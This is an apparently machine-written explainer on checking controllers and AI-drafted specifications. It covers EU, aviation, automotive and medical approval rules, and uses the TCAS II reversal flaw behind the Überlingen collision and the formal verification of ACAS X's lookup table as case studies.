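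Asking a model for a specification several times and taking the most common answer may still give a wrong one. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give an example in which 5 of 30 attempts were correct and 8 made the same mistake, so a vote would choose the wrong version. They instead have the model write each specification in two specially built languages whose expressions have different structures, and accept it only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

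The accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on one set of programming tasks and 96.2% on a harder set, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative methods. These were ordinary programming problems, not control policies, but making two checks differ in form could also help human reviewers.

Other tools use one language model to check another's output. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), one model extracts properties from documents and a second checks whether the properties match the original meaning. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the second will approve the first one's mistake.

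Language models can also draft the hazard list, but this introduces new ways for the audit to fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model, results attributed to different model versions, and reports sent out with unresolved validation errors. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. An audit that uses such a tool should therefore record the model version, the input and any unresolved errors with each result.

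### If a solver finds the faults, why keep the expert?

An expert often isn't needed to check rules against an exact requirement. A solver is faster, doesn't get tired, and can prove that no violation exists. Araballi and colleagues describe an expert reading through the rules to find unsafe ones, which is the part of the job that computers do best.

But the solver checks only the properties someone gives it. For the pole on the cart, someone had to think of the track as well as the pole's angle. A language model might also suggest the track, and may list familiar hazards better than a tired engineer. It is less likely to identify an unusual valve or a sensor that freezes in winter if nobody has written about them.

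Someone also has to check the model of the system against the real one. Suppose the solver proves that the invented craft can brake from 20 to 3 metres per second in the last 33 metres, as the earlier formula predicts. If the real engine takes half a second to respond, the craft falls at least 10 metres before it starts to slow down, and hits the ground at more than 11 metres per second. The delay doesn't appear in the rules or the proof, but a propulsion engineer could point it out without having read any of the rules.

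## Do regulators require readable rules for automated control?

The laws, standards and guidance for automated control mostly call for explanations suited to the people who use a system, along with test results, records and a documented safety argument. Papers on rule extraction, however, often imply that regulators would refuse to approve anything but readable rules. Such a requirement would give developers a strong reason to extract rules even if a solver did most of the checking.

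### The argument

The case for readable rules rests on three premises:

1. Regulators approve a controller only if someone accountable for it understands it.
2. Readable rules give that person the understanding.
3. A large neural network can't.

Araballi and colleagues make the argument most directly, claiming that a 16-rule policy can be "certified", unlike a network with 10,000 parameters. They apply this claim to healthcare, finance and aviation, but cite no law or standard. The difference in size is also smaller in their own case. Going by the layer sizes they give, the part of their network that chooses the thrust has 4,866 weights and constants, while the 16 rules contain 544 numbers.

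Caillière and Museux write in *État de l’art de l’apprentissage par renforcement de politiques déclaratives*, a survey from the French company Thales, that a policy must be interpretable before critical industries can deploy it. Their example is air traffic control, where controllers follow internationally standardised procedures. If software proposes that an aircraft climb or change course, the controller has to relate the proposal to those procedures.

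Caillière and Museux argue that rule sets are not inherently readable, although they are commonly assumed to be. A rule may have too many conditions, the set may have too many rules, and one rule's conclusion may be a condition in another. They add that researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of interpretability. A regulator who wanted to require readable rules would therefore have trouble writing a test for them.

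*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023) describes explainability and formal verifiability as "often required" for safety-critical applications, again without citing a regulation. The project trained fuzzy rules to control soldiers and tanks in the video game StarCraft 2. Its evidence of safety came from a solver and a model checker, which tested the rules against four written specifications. The developers used the readable rules to understand the counterexamples these tools found and correct the faults.

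An older version of the argument concerns domain experts rather than regulators. In *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2017) write that interpretable policies are "expected to yield higher acceptance from domain experts than black-box solutions". They cite a 2012 paper for this, and their own experiments tested controllers on three simulated tasks without measuring expert acceptance. In the industrial plants they have in mind, the learned policy sits above low-level controllers that engineers have already designed and that guarantee safety and stability, so an expert could reasonably accept a readable policy without having established that it is safe.

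### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it.

The transparency rules in the European Commission's online *Article 13*, as of July 2026, require providers to let deployers "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must supply instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and robustness, the circumstances that could reduce either, and foreseeable risks to health and safety. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any information the system can give to explain its output.

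None of this requires the logic to be readable. The hypothetical craft outputs a thrust such as 0.83, which an operator can interpret without seeing a rule. The operator would find it more useful to know that the provider had tested landings only from speeds below 15 metres per second.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The people who supervise a system in use must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

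These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which matters for fast controllers. The lunar lander's controller acts about 50 times a second, so nobody could check each action, and a stop button would not help when the craft is 10 metres above the ground. The provider would need something like an alarm and a backup controller even if the rules were readable.

Both articles concern people who use a system, not an expert who audits it before approval. For that earlier stage, Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documents that providers must prepare for the authorities. These must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms and the main design choices, and include test reports. This is the closest the Act comes to asking for readable rules, but a provider could probably meet the general-logic requirement by describing the network's structure, its training and the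 reward it maximises. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but it excludes critical infrastructure.

EU lawmakers clearly expected learned controllers to seek approval. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of technology codes for organisations that want authorisation to assess high-risk systems. One code covers expert systems and other symbolic AI, and another covers systems that "learn from their environment". The second code would be pointless if such systems could never pass. The high-risk requirements are the same for both.

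#### Which controllers, and from when

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates now depend on the type of controller:

| Controller | How the requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | directly | 2 December 2027 |
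| Safety components of medical devices and some other products that need outside assessment | directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | through new requirements in the machinery rules | by 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of aircraft and cars | through each sector's own rules, which must take the requirements into account | depends on those rules |

As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer who replaced a network with rules extracted from it could lose this exemption.

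Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's preamble, a system used solely to optimise performance or automate a task has no safety function. A thrust controller, whose purpose is to fly the craft, would still meet the definition because its failure could cause a crash.

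In May 2026, the Commission published the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help providers apply the definition. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives examples:

- A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that only gives traffic managers information is not.
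- A system that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability is high-risk, but one that forecasts demand is not, if other systems handle safety.

For infrastructure, the government must also have designated the operator as critical, so the same software can be high-risk at one company and not at another.

By these examples, the controllers that Lu and colleagues ran on a 5G network would probably not be high-risk, since the draft excludes network optimisation. The power-grid controller of Dmitruka and Freivalds is harder to classify, because rerouting power can prevent an overload but a mistake could cause one.

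Technical standards may eventually specify more precisely how much transparency is enough. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

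### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own requirements for AI. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA states that users, organisations and authorities need information about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context". It also considers a model's behaviour inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. An extracted rule set doesn't describe that data or process. An assessor of the lander rules would want to know, for example, in how many of the 5,000 recorded states the lander was low and fast.

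EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning similarly distinguishes between audiences. Pilots and other users need explanations they can act on during operation, while engineers, authorities and accident investigators need more detail before or after it. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but EASA left reinforcement learning for a later edition.

The formal rules are still at the proposal stage. In late 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2), and a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards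 such requirements. A controller that lands a craft by itself would normally belong to Level 3, advanced automation, so the specifications proposed in 2025 don't cover it.

The European Cockpit Association, an interest group for pilots, comes closer to demanding readable logic. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes its view that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Its view is not a legal requirement, but pilots have good reason to care because they have to take over when automation fails.

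The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance describes how the agency plans to develop its methods, and doesn't make readable logic a condition of approval. One of its principles is to distinguish "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A network with frozen weights and a rule set extracted from it are both "learned" AI. The roadmap also calls for starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience.

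The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. It focuses on how developers set requirements, manage data, train a model and verify the result, so it mainly requires traceable evidence rather than a model that people can read.

Developers who run the extracted rules instead of the network could seek approval under DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities already accept for ordinary software such as a rule program. Reviewers then read the requirements and code, so a short program helps. But developers must also trace the code to the requirements and test it against them.

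For lander Rule 10, someone would have to justify placing a centre at a tilt of 0.20 instead of 0.15. It is at 0.20 because K-means put a cluster there, which is no more a justification than saying that training produced a certain weight. Engineers could adopt the numbers as their own requirements if they could defend each one. That is realistic for the 30-entry gear table of Laflamme and colleagues, but much less so for the lander's 544 numbers.

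### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on safety-related AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, test it, and collect the results in an assurance argument. An assurance argument is a form of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An explanation of the model can support the argument, but the guidance doesn't require the model to be readable.

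The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, apply mainly to what the vehicle does. Manufacturers have to explain their safety concept to the approval authority, and examiners test the car on a track and on the road. As first adopted, the regulation included a requirement for vehicles that cut in from the next lane. If the other vehicle's sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car had to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, was more than

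closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35

with the speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the limit is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. The formula allows for a short delay followed by braking at 6 metres per second every second, the same rate as the invented craft. It is a trajectory property, and examiners can test it in the same way whether the car runs a neural network, extracted rules or handwritten code.

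The regulation also helps accident investigators by requiring the car to record when the automated system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. These records can show whether the driver or the system was driving, but not why the software chose an action. UN negotiators have since drafted broader rules for automated driving, which combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

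### Medical software

US law on medical software comes closest to rewarding readable logic. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. It recommends a plain-language summary of the software's logic or methods, a description of the underlying data, and the results of validation studies. The summary doesn't have to list every rule, and the explanation is meant for a clinician treating a particular patient. The exemption wouldn't cover an insulin pump that adjusts the dose by itself, because the pump makes no recommendation for a clinician to review.

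The FDA regulates software that doesn't meet the condition as a device, but doesn't ban it. In 2018, the agency authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported that the system detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of people without the disease.

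The authorisation of IDx-DR shows that regulators can approve a large network, although the system makes diagnoses and doesn't control a machine. Aviation regulators have also accepted collision-avoidance logic stored as large numerical tables.

The exemption complicates the case for readable rules, because software whose basis clinicians can review may receive less official scrutiny, on the assumption that they will catch its mistakes. That assumption may be too optimistic, since doctors in the intensive-care experiment by Nagendran and colleagues didn't look longer at the explanations when a recommendation was unsafe.

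### What readable rules could add to an approval

Readable rules can still make a reviewer's or investigator's work easier. Suppose the invented craft crashes, and its log shows a height of 10 metres, a downward speed of 20 metres per second and a thrust of 0.29. If the rule program was in control, investigators can quickly trace the low thrust to the LOW rule's formula, which subtracts 0.06 for every metre per second of downward speed. They can then search for other states with the same fault and check whether a repair removes it. If a network was in control, they could replay the state and get the same thrust, but they would need more experiments to find the cause.

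This advantage holds only if the rules were controlling the aircraft. If the network was controlling it, the extracted rules might explain an action the network never took, so investigators would first have to replay the network and check that the rules gave the same action.

Critics worry that people trust readable rules too much. An engineer who reads 16 sensible rules and signs the approval form has accepted responsibility, but may not know what the program will do when several rules apply at once. People in the Lincoln Laboratory study readily accepted faulty rule sets, so a regulator shouldn't treat a signature as proof that the engineer understands the program.

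This is a good reason to be careful with readable rules, but not to withhold them. A network's weights are even less useful to a reviewer, and a solver can use complete rules just as a person can. The danger is in counting a review as evidence without assessing how good it was.

In a safety case, the developer would have to report more than "Two engineers read the rules and found no faults", which is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the developer also reports that the engineers had the complete rules, that those rules control the system, how many planted faults the engineers found, and what a solver found for each hazard. None of the laws, standards and guidance described here sets a minimum detection rate for human reviewers, so the developer would have to propose one and defend it.

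## What does aircraft collision avoidance show about readable and unreadable logic?

TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) and its intended successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), are both designed as the last safeguard against mid-air collisions. TCAS II follows rules that people wrote and published, while ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of numbers that a computer calculated. Both give pilots the same kind of instruction, so they allow a rough comparison of readable and unreadable logic on one task. Neither uses a neural network or rules extracted from one.

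### TCAS II: rules that people wrote

TCAS II became compulsory in the United States in December 1993 for airliners with more than 30 passenger seats, according to Chludzinski (1999). It picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates the time until the closest approach every second. According to the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, above 20,000 feet TCAS warns of traffic 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot how to avoid the other aircraft. These advisories are always vertical. "Climb" means climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, and "increase climb" means climbing at 2,500. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one pilot hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

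In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson's group wrote a formal specification of TCAS II. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1994), in *Requirements specification for process-control systems*, wanted it to be "readable and reviewable" by aviation experts who are neither computer scientists nor mathematicians. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* reproduces one condition from a later model of the same logic. It classes another aircraft as "other traffic" in four cases:

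- Its altitude reports are lost and its bearing is invalid.
- Its altitude reports are lost and its distance is invalid.
- Its altitude reports are lost, its bearing and distance are valid, and it meets neither the condition for nearby traffic nor the one for a potential threat.
- It is on the ground.

A pilot can follow this without training in logic. A careful pilot may also notice that no case covers a distant aircraft that is flying normally and reporting its altitude. The pilot would have to look elsewhere in the specification to find out how TCAS classes that aircraft.

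### Advisories that didn't reverse

An advisory can become wrong after TCAS issues it, for example if one pilot does the opposite. Version 7 of TCAS II therefore added the ability to reverse an advisory when both aircraft have TCAS. Chludzinski reports that this version contained more than 300 changes, and that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested it on about two million simulated encounters based on real flight tracks. One of the main goals of the tests was to study the new reversal logic. The version airlines received could still reverse an advisory too late or not at all, so either the tests missed the weakness or the designers accepted it.

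Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, and Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, describe three rules that contributed to the problem:

- **Obedience:** each unit predicted its own aircraft's path as if the pilot would follow the advisory.
- **Priority:** only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal.
- **Separation:** if both aircraft were climbing or descending together, a unit could reverse to "climb" only if its aircraft was at least 100 feet above the other, and to "descend" only if it was at least 100 feet below.

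Each rule sounds sensible on its own. Pilots are supposed to obey, and giving one aircraft priority stops both from reversing at once. A reader could take the 100-foot margin for a precaution against sending the aircraft across each other's path. But two aircraft that start at the same height and descend together may never be 100 feet apart. A similar margin applied when the other aircraft had no TCAS. Chabert found "no operational reason" for it and concluded that someone had overlooked it when changing the logic after a similar problem was discovered in 1995.

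### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154M passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both aircraft had version 7. The BFU reconstructed the last minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing; both aircraft start to descend |
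| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev; the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in height |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

Under the rules Chabert describes, only the Tupolev's unit could start a reversal, because the BFU's report gives its transponder address as 154F38 in hexadecimal, which is lower than the Boeing's 894012. That unit calculated whether a climb would succeed by assuming the crew were about to climb, but they continued to descend. At 21:35:24, the separation rule would also have blocked a reversal.

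The BFU found no evidence of a TCAS malfunction. It named the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to descend against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed contradictory regulations about TCAS and poor staffing at the control centre. Chabert writes that TCAS worked as specified, but the reversal logic failed to achieve its purpose. Someone who checked the software against its specification would therefore have found nothing wrong.

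### Did reading, simulation or incidents reveal the flaw?

Analysts knew about the flaw more than two years before the collision. In early 2000, a project run by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found it using realistic encounters in which a pilot follows a controller's late instruction instead of the advisory. Knowing the written rules may have helped the analysts choose these encounters. They proposed a correction the same year. They also ran simulations on about 600,000 flight hours of French radar recordings and estimated that an encounter requiring a reversal would occur in French airspace every two months.

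Monitoring then showed the problem occurring in real flights. In Belgium in July 2001, a pilot descended against a "climb" advisory, and the aircraft passed 108 feet apart in height. When Chabert's team replayed the radar data, the reversal came one second before the closest approach. By 2006, Zeitlin and colleagues knew of 12 incidents, including Überlingen. They estimated that the flaw would cause one collision in Europe every four years. The estimate is rough because they based the frequency of such encounters on two cases at one airline.

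Recordings of real flights in the Boston area also showed that the obedience rule was unrealistic. Most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly to advisories, and a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction. Nobody could have learned this by reading the logic. Pilots' behavior also determined how much the flaw mattered. Zeitlin and colleagues calculated that the correction would reduce the overall risk only if pilots followed fewer than about 99% of advisories.

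Reading the logic was more useful once there was a correction to check. Experts from Johns Hopkins University and Lincoln Laboratory reviewed the correction's draft code by hand and found "a few significant logical errors". This is good evidence that experts can find faults in readable rules, although nobody knows how many they missed. Other teams simulated millions of encounters with the corrected logic. In encounters designed to provoke the flaw it was meant to fix, the corrected logic reduced near collisions by 46%. A near collision is when aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

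With the correction, the system no longer predicts that a pilot will obey once the aircraft is clearly moving the wrong way, and the separation rule is relaxed. The first draft would have helped in only about half of the cases, because it worked only when the disobedient aircraft also had priority. The Tupolev, which disobeyed at Überlingen, did have priority, and Chabert says that either the first draft or the improved one could have made a reversal possible there.

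Although the logic was readable, the repair was slow. Chabert's team had a mature draft in 2004, but the American standards committee was only starting to revise the standard in October 2006. It published the revision, version 7.1, in 2008. A European Union regulation of December 2011 made version 7.1 compulsory, but gave aircraft already in service until December 2015 to comply, almost 16 years after the discovery. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA expected older versions to stay in use in the United States "for the foreseeable future where authorized".

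### ACAS X: a table that a computer calculated

The FAA's designers built ACAS X by modeling how aircraft are likely to move, with and without an advisory, and setting a penalty for each bad outcome, rather than by writing rules for choosing an advisory. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that the penalty for a near collision is the most important, and that the penalty for disturbing the pilot with an advisory is a lesser one.

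A computer then finds the cheapest advisory for each state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. The cost of choosing advisory a in state s has the same form as the shield's risk formula, with P again the probability of each next state:

cost(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ P(s, a, s′) × lowest cost(s′)

The lowest costs for the later states are already known, because the computer calculated them first.

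Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 5. If the risk of a near collision is 3% without an advisory and 1% with "climb", the expected penalties are 30 and 10 + 5 = 15, so the table recommends climbing. If the risks are 0.3% and 0.1%, the expected penalties are 3 and 1 + 5 = 6, so the table gives no advisory even though climbing would be safer. An expert who disagrees can dispute the penalties of 1,000 and 5 without looking at the table.

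The version of the collision avoidance system that Jeannin and colleagues examined has two linked tables, with about 699,000 and 38 million points. Together they cover about 649 billion situations. Reading the advice for all of them at one per second would take more than 20,000 years.

Even that would not be enough, because most real situations fall between the points of the table. ACAS X then averages the scores of the surrounding points, which can produce advice that none of them gives. In this invented example, higher scores are better:

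| | At one point | At the next point | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Descend | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| No advisory | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best choice is "climb" at one point, "descend" at the next, and "no advisory" halfway between them. Blended fuzzy rules can surprise a reader in the same way.

### Checking the table by proof

Jeannin and colleagues checked the table without reading it. They first worked out where the other aircraft could be for each advisory to prevent a near collision. They assumed that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot obeys the advisory. They proved these safe regions correct with KeYmaera, a program for proofs about moving systems. Another program then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 points.

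A point counted as a counterexample if its advice was outside the safe region and another advisory would have been safe. There were about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points) when pilots took three seconds to respond, and 15.6 billion (2.4%) when they responded at once. The other points were not all safe, because they include situations in which no advisory could be proved safe.

One counterexample can be checked by hand. The pilot is climbing at 50 feet per second, and the other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so the horizontal gap closes in about 22 seconds. If neither pilot did anything, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart in height. But the table advises "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet, while the other aircraft descends about 1,111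 feet. The height difference is then 1,200 − 155 − 1,111 = −66 feet, so the advice causes a near collision.

The ACAS X developers traced this fault mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and started to improve that estimate. Jeannin and colleagues report that other counterexamples also led to design changes.

In some counterexamples, the table gives no advisory when it should. In one, another aircraft is descending from 1,000 feet above, 150 feet away horizontally. If the pilot climbs for a second before receiving a "descend" advisory, the aircraft come within 99.84 feet vertically and 484 feet horizontally. This only just counts as a near collision, because the limits are 100 and 500 feet.

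The 15 billion counterexamples are not a count of expected accidents, and 2.3% of points doesn't mean 2.3% of encounters, because the points are closer together where the danger is greater. The proof also assumed that the pilot would follow the same advisory for the rest of the encounter, whereas ACAS X would often correct it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to later advisories. The 2015 comparison also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for coordination with another aircraft, and it checked only the points, so it could have missed faults between them.

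Jeannin and colleagues suggested replacing the table's advice with a proven safe action when necessary, which would work as a shield. The safe regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them to check each new version of it.

### Approval and newer versions

The FAA sponsored independent checking well before ACAS X was finished. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) reports that its authors' group became the independent verification team in 2013. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) called the new approach "a significant challenge for verification and certification".

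The standards bodies accepted ACAS X anyway. In 2018, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published a joint standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and ACAS Xo, the version for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. The FAA also issued a technical standard order, TSO-C219, that lets manufacturers seek approval for their equipment.

Standards for drones followed, with ACAS Xu for larger drones in 2020 and ACAS sXu for smaller drones in 2022. The standards bodies have also been working on ACAS Xr, for helicopters and air taxis.

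### What carries over to learned controllers

ACAS X shows that regulators can accept a controller whose logic they can't read. The rules in TCAS II were readable, yet they contained a serious flaw even after expert work and millions of simulations. Those rules did help analysts explain the flaw, and reading the correction exposed errors in it. This history doesn't show which system is safer, because TCAS II has been in service for many more years and its faults have had more time to appear.

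ACAS X could also repeat the mistake behind the obedience rule. The model used in its design has pilots respond within five seconds, with a set acceleration. If real pilots don't do this, the table may be wrong in ways nobody could see from its numbers. An expert could question the assumption by reading the model's description, which is much shorter than the table.

Approval of ACAS X doesn't imply that a large learned network would be equally acceptable. Dynamic programming calculates the best action for every state in the model's grid, including rare emergencies. Reinforcement learning improves a network mainly in the states it encounters during training, so it may perform poorly in others.

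A table is also easier to check. The 649 billion points come from only six measurements and the current state of the advisory:

187 × 37 × 101 × 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 = 648,591,384,375

Each factor is the number of values for one variable. The lunar lander's eight variables, at 25 values each, would give about 153 billion points, so a computer might be able to check its network in a similar way. But the check would prove less, because a network's output can change between any two tested states, whereas a table's points determine its advice everywhere in between. A network that works from camera images would have far too many possible inputs to check even on a coarse grid.

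Researchers have trained experimental neural networks to imitate the ACAS Xu table in much less memory. Genin, Papusha and colleagues note in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that others have verified about 50 safety-related properties of these networks. One is that the network should not issue an alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This is a state-action property, which concerns the advisory given in a single state, so the proof doesn't cover a series of advisories. Genin and colleagues list the combined effect of many decisions, the number of possible states and the opaqueness of the networks among the main difficulties in verifying them.
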